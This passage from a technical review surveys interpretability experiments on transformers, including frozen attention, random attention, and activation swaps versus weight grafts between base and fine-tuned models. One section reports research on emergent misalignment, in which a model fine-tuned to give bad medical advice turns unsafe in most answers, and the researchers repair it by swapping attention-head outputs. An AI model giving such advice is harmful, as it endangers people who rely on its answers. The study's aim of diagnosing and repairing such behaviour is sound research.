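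Many of the experiments cited for fixed attention involve training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reviews several of them, including translation models that kept their quality with fixed patterns in all but one head of each encoder layer. It concludes that much of attention's dependence on the input is unnecessary for performing tasks. But the translation models were trained with the fixed patterns in place, so their other parts could learn to compensate.

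*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) uses a design between the two. It inserts average attention patterns into generative models of 124 million and 1 billion parameters partway through training, then continues training both the altered model and an unaltered copy. In the replacement runs, both start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data in the same order. Balogh's claim about harmful MLP blocks needed this control. The comparison can show whether a partly trained model can adapt to fixed patterns, but not how much a finished model relies on varying them.

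### A pattern saved from the same input

Ablating a head changes the content that later heads receive, and it may also make them attend to different positions. Reusing saved attention patterns separates these effects. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a procedure in which the experimenter runs the model normally and records every pattern, then runs it again on the same input with the chosen heads ablated and the recorded patterns in place. The outputs of later heads can then change only through their values. In that study the results were similar to those of ordinary ablation, so changes in where later heads attended probably added little to the damage.

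Saved patterns also make attention linear. If the stream at each position s changes by δ(s) and A stays fixed, the head's output changes by exactly

O · Σₛ A(t, s) · V · δ(s)

When attention is frozen, doubling a change to the residual stream doubles its effect, and the effects of two changes add up. Neither is true of ordinary attention, because the stream affects the queries and keys as well as the values, and the softmax is nonlinear.

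Ameisen and colleagues relied on this property in their local replacement models for language. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied it to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in steps. The paper studied FLUX.1's early blocks, where the text and the image have separate MLPs and interact only through attention.

To explain why a particular feature responded in one part of an image, Mazur and colleagues built the same kind of local replacement model, using attention patterns saved from one step of a run on a prompt. They also held the set of active transcoder features fixed, which made everything leading up to the feature a linear map plus a constant. This let them write the feature's total input as an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors, prompt tokens and noisy image patches. A single backward pass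 through the model gives all the contributions. Because the frozen attention patterns connect text positions to image positions, they could also trace how a word influenced part of the image.

As with Ameisen and colleagues' local models, the output on the saved input matches the original model's output regardless of what the features mean. Mazur and colleagues therefore tested their explanations by strengthening or weakening features while attention ran normally. In ten of the experiments, people compared images without knowing which came from the altered model. The model tends to give an object its usual colour, and changing features chosen from the traced graph overcame this tendency more often than changing the target feature alone.

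### Effects that work by moving attention

A saved pattern hides any effect that comes from changing where a head attends. In the worked example, suppose an earlier component changes the keys on prompt A but leaves the values at 10 and 2. If this changes the pattern from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the original head's output falls from 9.2 to 2.8. With the saved pattern, the output stays at 9.2, so the component seems to have no influence.

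In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used saved attention patterns and transcoders to study how Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets. They state that the effects they compute "will not account for features' impact on the model's attention *patterns*", but the mechanism they found depends on this impact. Given a first line ending in "stayed", the largest model they traced ended its second line with "laid". Near the end of the second line, certain features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound of the rhyme. With saved patterns, their method can trace the rhyme features moving forward but not what made the heads attend to them.

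Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested the missing step separately. They took couplets that the models had completed with a correct rhyme and strongly suppressed the features that signal the approaching end of a line. In all but the smallest model, fewer than 20% of the new completions rhymed. They then identified the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most under such suppression. This time they left the features unchanged and moved that attention to the start-of-text marker. Accuracy was again far below the original 100%, though 20 to 30 points higher than when they suppressed the features. Redirecting these heads' attention reproduced much of the effect, but the features also seem to act in other ways. Moving the attention of five randomly chosen heads would help show how much of the fall in accuracy came from general damage to the model.

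It is also possible to explain the pattern itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. It relies on the fact that the score, before the softmax, is a product of the streams at two positions. If the stream at t is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and the stream at s is a sum with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ, the score is

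S(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

where W combines Q and K, including the division by √d. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributed to the match. Terms for constants and for whatever the features fail to capture complete the sum.

In one example, a prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". An explanation based on frozen patterns shows only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", not why it attended there. The new method showed that the relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

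As a control in this experiment, Kamath and colleagues froze the patterns of all the heads they weren't changing. They then needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. This suggests that other heads had been compensating by attending to "Sally" when the changed heads stopped.

In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. With frozen attention patterns, the traced influence came from similar features on the word "banana" in both cases, which didn't explain why the answers differed. The two cases differed in which heads carried the influence. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt, the answer changed to "No". They had expected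 the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

The method explains attention scores, but an attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare. With two positions, the first weight is 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)), so lowering the second score increases this weight as much as raising the first score by the same amount. To understand why a head attended to one word, an experimenter may therefore need to know why it gave little weight to the others, and so far experimenters have to find those reasons by hand. Kamath and colleagues also had to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders to keep track of individual heads, which made the influences that pass through MLP blocks nonlinear again.

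### Training with random attention

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small transformers from scratch with parts of attention frozen at random values. In one version they froze only the query and key matrices. The pattern in that version still depends on the input, because the vectors that these matrices compare do. In another version they froze the pattern itself, so each position always received the same random mixture of the others. They compared both with ordinary transformers:

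| Version | Finding a listed value | Adding ten-digit numbers | Sentiment of reviews | Log perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 2.78 |
| Random queries and keys | 97.0% | 100% | 90.9% | 3.07 |
| Random fixed pattern | 11.2% | 100% | 92.6% | 3.73 |

In the first task, the model received up to 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one pair, and had to output the second. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. A fixed attention pattern can't do this, because the position to attend to changes with each input. The model with a fixed pattern did about as well as random guessing among the listed second symbols, which would be right around 13% of the time.

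With random queries and keys, the model did learn to form induction heads. The query and key matrices stayed random, but the rest of the network learned to produce vectors for which they gave useful results. Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer of this kind, with trained values and a trained MLP block, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions, provided the inputs stay within a bounded range. They describe the model's language modelling as competitive, although its log perplexity was 0.29 higher than the ordinary model's, which makes its perplexity about 34% higher. The model with a fixed attention pattern had 2.6 times the perplexity of the ordinary model.

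The same experiments suggest that MLP blocks do most of the memorizing. Dong and colleagues trained the models to memorize random pairings. The ordinary model stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter, the model with random queries and keys stored 2.25, and the one with a fixed attention pattern stored 2.18. A model with trained attention but random, frozen MLP blocks stored only 1.13.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found something similar when it continued to train a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with its attention weights frozen at their learned values. The model could still memorize sequences of about 40 tokens, 80% of the length a fully trainable model memorized, if a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples. At one in 50,000, it memorized none. Part of the MLP blocks' advantage may come from their capacity, since they contain about twice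 as many weights as the attention heads in this model.

These experiments show what a network can learn without trained attention, but not what an ordinary network uses attention for, because the two may solve the task differently. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) gives an example with one-layer transformers that add 7 to a three-digit number. The models learned to do this perfectly with either the attention weights or the MLP weights frozen at random values. But in an ordinary trained model, setting the attention output to zero reduced accuracy per digit from 100% to 32%, and setting the MLP output to zero reduced it to 12%. Setting outputs to zero may overstate the model's reliance on them, as it does in other ablations, but this model clearly relied on both parts.

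A model's design also affects how training divides computation between attention and the MLP block. Smithline and Mascioli split the MLP block into four experts and used one per token, keeping the total number of parameters the same. With the block removed, the trained model kept 44% accuracy, compared with 12% for the model with an unsplit block, because attention had learned to do more of the addition.

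A failure to learn can be more informative than a success. Smithline and Mascioli's standard model reached only 4% on addition modulo 113 with random MLP weights, but 100% with random attention weights. Some other designs with random MLP weights did much better on average, but their results varied enormously between training runs, so a single failed run could reflect bad luck in training rather than a limit on what the network can compute.

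### Replacing attention with a sequential module

Attention compares positions directly, however far apart they are. A sequential module instead reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (Ren, Collins et al., 2026) tested whether such modules could replace attention in DeiT, a family of transformers that classify images. Some of the modules were LSTMs, a design from the 1990s, and others used the more recent Mamba design. Each module read the image patches in both directions and learned to imitate the output of the attention layer it replaced and to classify the images. The rest of the model stayed fixed.

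For the largest of the three models, which has 12 layers, accuracy was as follows:

| Layers replaced | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| First three | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Last three | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| All twelve | 79.7% | 73.8% |

The last three layers were the easiest to replace in all three model sizes and with both kinds of module. Attention in these layers is sparser, concentrating on fewer patches, and Ren and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to imitate. When they forced the models to discard more patches, the gap between the original and fully replaced versions narrowed, which supports their explanation.

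What a Mamba module keeps in its summary also depends on the input, so the test doesn't show that late attention could work without varying patterns. The loss in accuracy depends on how well the replacement trains as well as on what the original layer contributed. In the largest model, replacing all twelve layers with LSTMs gave slightly higher accuracy than replacing only the first three. The later LSTMs may have learned to correct the earlier ones' errors, which fixed attention layers could not do.

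Language modeling may be harder for sequential modules than image classification is. A classifier can often work from a summary of the image, but a language model may need one exact name from thousands of tokens earlier. Ren and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the limited memory of recurrent models prevents such exact retrieval, so a replacement that doesn't reduce accuracy on images could still fail on a long document.

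## Swapping parts between two models

Since a swap between two models can only reveal where they differ, the choice of the second model decides what the test can find.

Most experimenters pair a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, meaning a copy trained further on new data. Two models trained separately from scratch make a much worse pair, even if they share a design and a dataset. Shuffling the neurons in an MLP block doesn't change its output if we shuffle the weights on both sides to match, so nothing in training ties a computation to a particular neuron. Swapping neuron 500 between two such models would exchange unrelated computations. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so neuron 500 still computes much the same thing as before. Any effect of a swap must then come from what the extra training changed.

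### What a part outputs and what it stores

Experimenters can swap a component between two models in two ways. In an activation swap, they run both models on the same input and copy the component's output from one run into the other. In a weight graft, they copy the component's weights into the other model, where the component computes its own output from whatever input it receives.

Suppose the component computes f(θ, h), where θ stands for its weights and h for its input. If we put the tuned model's component into the base model, the activation swap inserts f(θ_tuned, h_tuned) and the weight graft inserts f(θ_tuned, h_base). The two differ whenever training also changed something upstream. Take a component that simply multiplies its input by a weight:

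| What training changed | Base model | Tuned model | Base with activation swap | Base with weight graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier components only | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 2 |
| This weight only | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Both, with no input in the base model | 2 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the first row, the activation swap has a large effect even though training didn't change this component, which only passes on a change from earlier in the model. The weight graft correctly shows no effect. In the last row, the weight graft is misleading. Training changed the weight, and the change matters in the tuned model, but the base model lacks the input that the change acts on.

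Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, ran both kinds of swap on the same pairs of models, mainly the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They studied six simple instructions, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters. Written answers were too unstable to score thousands of swaps, so they used an internal measure. They recorded the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference over many prompts. The result is a direction that represents the instruction. Adding it to the base model's stream at middle or late layers made that model follow the instruction much more often, so the direction does affect behaviour. The effect of a swap is then

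(score after the swap − base score) / (tuned score − base score)

where the score is the similarity between the stream and this direction.

Activation swaps identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight grafts identified mostly MLP neurons in early layers. When Sun and colleagues ablated a few of the top heads, performance fell sharply, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons did even more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. The middle heads also attended far more to the words of the instruction in the trained model than in the base model. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons hold much of what training added, and that the middle heads collect the result and pass it on.

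They also traced which neurons feed into the heads found by activation swaps. On average, about 35% of these neurons were also among the top neurons found by weight grafting. Chance would produce almost no overlap, since the model has more than 200,000 neurons. But some overlap is expected because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same score. Better support comes from a test of behaviour, in which Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of components into the base model. It followed instructions better with the components found by weight grafting than with those found by activation swaps.

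Some of the contrast between heads and neurons may come from the method. When grafting a head, Sun and colleagues copied its query and output matrices but not its key and value matrices, which several heads share in many of these models. The test therefore could not detect changes that training made to keys or values. Their main rankings also come from grafting one component at a time, which would miss a component like the one in the last row of the table. They studied only the six instructions for which they could extract a reliable direction, so the pattern may not hold for instructions that the model represents less neatly.

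### The crossed design

To find changes that only work together, an experimenter has to test them both separately and together. Suppose we split a base model and its tuned version into an early and a late half, and measure how well each combination performs a task:

| | Base late half | Tuned late half |
|---|---|---|
| **Base early half** | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Tuned early half** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Training raised the score by 0.80 in total. The tuned early half alone adds 0.20 and the tuned late half alone adds 0.25, which makes 0.45. The remaining 0.35 belongs to neither half alone. Statisticians call it the interaction:

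0.90 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.35

It is also the difference between two measurements of the same swap. Replacing the base late half with the tuned one adds 0.25 when the early half is from the base model and 0.60 when the early half is tuned.

Testing only one of these combinations gives a misleading answer. Putting the tuned late half into the base model produces 0.25 of the 0.80 improvement, which suggests that the late half accounts for 31% of it. Putting the base late half into the tuned model suggests that the late half accounts for 75%. Measured this second way, the early half seems to account for 69%, so the two shares add up to 144%.

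The interaction can also be negative. If either tuned half scored 0.80 alone and both together scored 0.90, the interaction would be −0.60. Each half would then be nearly sufficient and neither would be necessary. Replacing either tuned half with its base version would lower the score by only 0.10, so an experimenter who tried only these swaps might conclude that neither half had learned the task.

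The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the score. If the effects of the two halves in the table added on the scale of probabilities, the two together would score 0.55. If they added on the scale of log-odds, the two together would score about 0.68. The actual score of 0.90 is higher than both, so this example has an interaction on either scale. If the actual score had been 0.68, there would have been an interaction only on the scale of probabilities.

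### Late layers that depend on early ones

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used the crossed design to ask whether the changes that training makes to late layers work without the changes to early ones. In the method, which Zhou calls first-divergence cross-patching, the base and tuned models continue the same prompt, each always choosing its most likely next token, until they first disagree. At that position, Zhou runs all four combinations of early and late layers and measures

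Y = log( p(t⁺) / p(t⁻) )

where t⁺ is the token that the tuned model chose and t⁻ is the base model's choice. The interaction C is the effect of the tuned late layers on Y when the early layers are tuned, minus their effect when the early layers come from the base model.

Here, swapping activations is equivalent to swapping weights. Late layers get all their information about the text from the stream that enters them, so feeding the base model's whole stream into the tuned model's late layers gives the same result as putting all the tuned model's late weights into the base model.

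Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, cutting each model at about 60% of its depth. On average, the tuned late layers raised Y by 0.76 after base early layers and by 2.44 after tuned ones, so C was 1.68 (95% interval 1.60 to 1.76). These increases multiply the odds in favour of the tuned model's token by about 2 and 11. That token became the most likely in 22% of cases with base early layers and in 51% with tuned early layers. C was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53. Someone who swapped late layers only within the tuned model would have seen just the 2.44 increase and might have concluded that instruction following is located in those layers.

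Several checks make an artefact less likely. Zhou moved the cut from 40% of the depth to the final layer, and C stayed positive in every pair, although it shrank to 0.34 when only the last layer was swapped. To test whether the two models' parts line up, Zhou fitted a rotation that brought their streams into closer agreement, which changed the average C only from 1.609 to 1.615. The choice of position matters more. C at randomly chosen later disagreements was 56% as large as at the first one, so the headline figure doesn't represent a typical token.

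A larger change in the late layers does not always depend more on the early layers that came with it. Zhou found a clear exception in OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on maths. On maths prompts, its late layers raised Y by 3.43 after the base model's early layers, which had never received the maths training, and by 3.28 after its own.

C varied widely across seven fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, all tested on the same 1,400 prompts. It was −0.54 for OpenMath2 and 2.20 for the final version of Tulu, a model trained in stages to follow instructions. Earlier stages of Tulu scored 0.46 and 1.73. Part of this spread may reflect which tokens were compared, because each model first disagrees with the base model at different positions. C also varied with the subject of the prompts. For a model further trained on biomedical text, it was 0.02 on the shared prompts but 0.28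 on biomedical ones.

The released models differ in too many ways to show why C varies. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models to produce identical answers in four formats, such as plain text or JSON. One model in each pair received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other received an arbitrary code, such as "::DAX::", whose meaning it had to learn. The training was otherwise the same. C was higher with the codes in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already recognize "answer in JSON", while only the tuned early layers can recognize a code.

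The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. It varied from 3.1 to 9.5 between training runs of the Qwen model. Zhou also had to change the comparison token t⁻ during the analysis, because the original rule had chosen different tokens for the two models in almost every case. Without a comparison token, the effect on Qwen was 2.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05. In Llama, C was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes. In those runs, the tuned late layers had a larger effect when combined with the base model's early layers than with their own, as expected if the tuned early layers had already produced part of that effect.

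All these figures concern the next token. Zhou didn't have the mixed models write whole answers, but did test whether a single token can affect the rest of an answer. On school maths problems, making a tuned model use the base model's token where the two first disagreed lowered its final accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

### Two routes to a new fact

Swaps can also divide a model by position in the text instead of by layer. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used such swaps in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* to find out how models recall facts learned in fine-tuning. Their updated paper, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, appeared at ICLR 2026.

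Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters, on about 1,000 invented films with real actors. They gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and checked whether the first token of the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens. A tuned model could recall the name in two ways. It might add the co-star to the residual stream while processing "Brad Pitt", so that later components only need to copy it, or it might look up the co-star at the last word of the prompt.

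An activation swap separates these possibilities poorly. Replacing the whole stream at the last word brings in everything that attention has already moved there from "Brad Pitt" and overwrites what the other model had computed. Nief and colleagues instead process the text one token at a time and choose which model's weights to use for each token. At a grafted position, the tuned weights act on whatever the base model has produced so far. Later positions then read the keys and values computed there.

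In all four models, using the tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last word restored nearly all of the tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy close to zero. So at least one of the two routes is necessary, and together they are nearly sufficient.

How well a single route worked depended on the model. With tuned weights only at the last word, Gemma got 53% of the co-stars right, compared with 100% for the fully tuned model. It must have retrieved them from the base model's representation of the actor. GPT-2 XL did better with the other route, getting 28% right with tuned weights only at the actor's name. So either route is enough for some facts, while others need both. Tuned weights at the words in between also helped GPT-2 XL and Pythia when one of the two main positions was tuned as well, so these models probably have further routes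 that the experiment didn't separate.

A language model trained only on sentences in which actor A comes before actor B usually can't answer when the prompt names B first. Nief and colleagues used this weakness to find out which components perform the lookup at the last word. They trained one model on a single order and another on both, then copied weights from the second into the first at the last word. In Gemma and Llama, copying the MLP blocks and the output matrices of attention (O in the earlier formula) from the last quarter of the layers transferred most of the ability. Without the output matrices, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The query, key and value matrices mattered little here, but both models had already learned to answer this kind of question. When the recipient was a base model without this training, it also needed attention weights from a model trained on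 similar sentences about other actors.

These tests use artificial facts and templated sentences. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewritten versions of each. The two positions together again restored nearly everything, but each route alone restored less than it had with the invented films. The same happened when they trained more gently and mixed in ordinary text. Heavy training on a narrow dataset may therefore exaggerate how often one route is enough.

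### Seventeen attention heads

An exploratory experiment from 2026 used activation swaps to study a harmful behaviour. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which narrow training of this kind makes a model misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. According to the experimenter, these matrices were in the MLP blocks.

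The experimenter divided the model into 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks. The search for a useful set had four steps:

1. Keep the 200 units whose weights the fine-tuning had changed most.
2. Copy each unit's output from the clean model into the tuned one, and keep the units that moved multiple-choice medical answers clearly towards the safe option.
3. Discard units whose replacement harmed performance on school science questions.
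4. Add the remaining units one at a time, keeping each one only if the set as a whole improved and the science score stayed within a limit.

The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. The experimenter then had each version of the model write answers to 36 new medical questions, and another language model rated the answers without knowing which version had written them:

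| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Tuned model with 17 heads' outputs from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Tuned model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Tuned model with one direction removed from its stream | 10 | 8 | 18 |

With only 36 questions, chance could easily explain the difference between 27 and 30, but not the difference between 3 and 27. The result was similar in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of training. Replacing 14 units raised its safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model.

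Replacing the outputs of attention heads with those from a clean model can undo a change to the MLP blocks, which may seem odd. The experimenter's explanation is that fine-tuning built no new mechanism and only shifted the balance between existing ones. Putting three examples in the prompt also worked, which fits this explanation because it shows that the tuned model could still produce safe answers. But the heads may also just be passing on changes made elsewhere, like the component in the first row of the earlier table. The clean model read the same text, so its head outputs reflected everything it had computed up to that point.

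Copying the 17 heads' weights from the clean model into the tuned one would test this. But if the fine-tuning changed only MLP weights, the heads' weights are identical in both models, and copying them would change nothing. The experimenter hopes eventually to build the repair into the tuned model's weights, so that the clean model needn't run alongside it, and copying these heads' weights couldn't do that. If only MLP weights changed, every head should also have scored zero in the first step of the search, and the published account doesn't explain how any heads passed.

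The controls gave mixed results. Swapping seventeen randomly chosen units moved the multiple-choice medical score by 1.5, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads. But swapping the selected heads also moved the score on science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so the effect wasn't confined to medicine. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%, so the swap did no visible harm.

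The experimenter also tried to make the clean model worse by adding the average difference between the two models' streams. This seemed to work completely on multiple-choice questions, where the margin in favour of safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, compared with 19.9 for a random direction of the same size. In written answers, the number rated safe fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, but the random direction also lowered it to 12. Only two answers were unsafe, compared with one for the random direction. The experimenter didn't copy the 17 heads' outputs from the tuned model into the clean one, so the results don't show whether those heads are enough to produce the bad advice as well as to prevent it.

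The experimenter asks readers to trust the direction of each finding more than the exact numbers. The work covers two models, each trained once, and a language model rather than a doctor judged the answers. Both fine-tunes used LoRA on fixed weights. The experimenter doubts the method would work as well after training that changes all the weights, because the two models' parts might no longer correspond. "Safe" means only that the altered model did about as well as the clean one on these questions.

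### Large weight changes and important ones

A cheaper way to look for the effects of training is to see where the weights changed most. This works badly. In the medical experiment, the rank correlation between how much the fine-tuning had changed a unit and how much replacing the unit affected behaviour was −0.17. The reason is clear from an approximation that Sun and colleagues use to speed up their search. Like the attribution methods that Li and Subramani used, it multiplies the size of each change by the score's sensitivity to it. For small changes, the effect of grafting a component is roughly

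Σ Δθ · ∂F/∂θ

summed over its weights, where Δθ is how much training changed a weight and F is the score. A large change therefore has no effect if the score isn't sensitive to that weight.

Scoring all the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B took 6 seconds with this approximation and about 25 hours by grafting them one by one. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons, but agreement fell to 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues therefore use the approximation to find candidates and exact grafts to confirm them.

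Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar mismatch at the level of whole layers. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the last layers most, but the middle layers seemed to matter more for performance. The evidence from swaps is very weak, because the differences amount to a few questions in a thousand. When they put blocks of tuned layers into the base version of OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.001 for the first fifth of the layers and 0.002 for the last fifth, and rose by 0.003 for middle layers.

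Their training experiments had larger effects. Fine-tuning only the second of five equal blocks of layers in OLMo 2 7B gave a score of 37.5% on school maths problems, compared with 28% for fine-tuning all layers with LoRA. This shows where new training works best when it is confined to one block, but ordinary fine-tuning may still store what it learns elsewhere.

Grafting whole layers can also combine skills from two fine-tuned models. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on maths in English and another on general instructions in a second language. They built a new model with the first and last few layers from the language copy and the middle layers from the maths copy, and tested it on maths problems in that language. The figures are average scores in per cent, with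 the same default arrangement of layers for every language:

| Language | Base model | Language copy | Maths copy | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The combined model did better than both models it was made from in Swahili and Telugu, but worse than the maths copy in the two languages that the base model already handled better. Bandarkar and colleagues say the results support the view that models trained mostly on English reason in their middle layers and use their outer layers to translate into and out of an internal representation close to English.

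Bandarkar and colleagues took the middle layers from the maths copy and the outer layers from the language copy because the maths copy had kept its improvement when they returned its first five and last two layers, 22% of the model, to their original weights. But it also kept its improvement when they undid the smallest 20 to 30% of the weight changes, wherever those were in the model, and training had barely changed the first five layers. The result for the outer layers is therefore weak evidence that maths is located in the middle. A stronger test would also build the opposite combination, with the language copy in the middle and the maths copy on the outside, and check that it did worse.

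## Why the drop in performance can mislead

When we divided the effect of training between the two halves of a model, the shares added up to 144%. The same problem arises when an experimenter replaces parts of a single model one at a time, and it can make an essential part look useless.

### Two heads that can do the same job

Suppose a task depends on heads A and B, and the model fails completely without both. The result of replacing just one depends on how the two combine:

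| How the task uses the heads | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum of the two | Loss without both | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both are needed | 100% | 100% | 200% | 100% | 50% |
| Each supplies half | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The losses from single replacements can therefore add up to anything from 0% to 200% of the effect.

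Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the total. Imagine removing the heads one after another and charging each with the loss that occurs when it goes. If either head is enough, the one that goes first costs nothing and the other costs 100%. If the task needs both, the one that goes first costs 100% and the other nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each head 50% in both cases. For n heads, the value of head i is

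φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

where v(S) is the model's performance when only the heads in S remain. But a value of 50% doesn't tell us whether the model would survive the loss of that head. For that, an experimenter has to compare the loss without both heads with the sum of the single losses.

Exact Shapley values also require testing every possible set of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Testing all pairs takes only 10,296 runs per prompt, but it would miss a group of three heads in which any one is enough to maintain performance.

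*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs much less computation. It replaces the signal in each connection between components during a normal run, as in a test of necessity, and restores it during a run on an edited prompt, as in a test of sufficiency. If either of two connections is enough to produce the behaviour, replacing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the model needs both, only replacement has an effect, because losing either connection destroys the behaviour.

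One study used searches in two directions to sort connections in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, then checked the result by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one had little effect when the sorting had classed either as enough. Such connections almost always came from components with the same function, so function is a sensible guide to which parts to remove together. The approach roughly doubles the computation a search requires. It also assumes that the searches in the two directions keep about the same number of connections. If one keeps many more, connections whose effects add up can look jointly necessary.

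Restoring a head and replacing it can have effects of very different sizes. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the correct and the wrong name in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Restoring one head that copies the name raised the margin by 2.58, while replacing it in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring them alone had almost no effect, because their signal is useful only if other heads act on it.

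The disagreement shrinks when the edited prompt is very similar to the original. The correlation between the two directions' rankings of heads was 0.92 when the edit only swapped the names, and 0.51 when it removed the repetition of a name. But swapping only the names also made the replacement test miss part of the mechanism, as none of the circuit's four induction heads were any longer among the 26 it ranked most important.

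Replacing more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the margin when the circuit was intact, but lowered it by about 1.08 when the circuit was replaced. A group of heads can therefore help or harm the same task, depending on which other heads have been replaced.

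If replacing two parts together lowers performance by more than the sum of the drops from replacing each alone, redundancy is a likely explanation, but errors can also build up across several substitutes. Replacing random groups of the same size helps distinguish between these explanations, since errors should build up there too.

### When later parts compensate

Two heads can also be redundant if one contributes little until the other is replaced. To measure this, we need to distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when we replace the component but hold every other component at its original value. The total effect is the change when later components can respond to the replacement. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the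 other 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later components compensate for a replaced one in a model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at a time with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred token. When the replacement was in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

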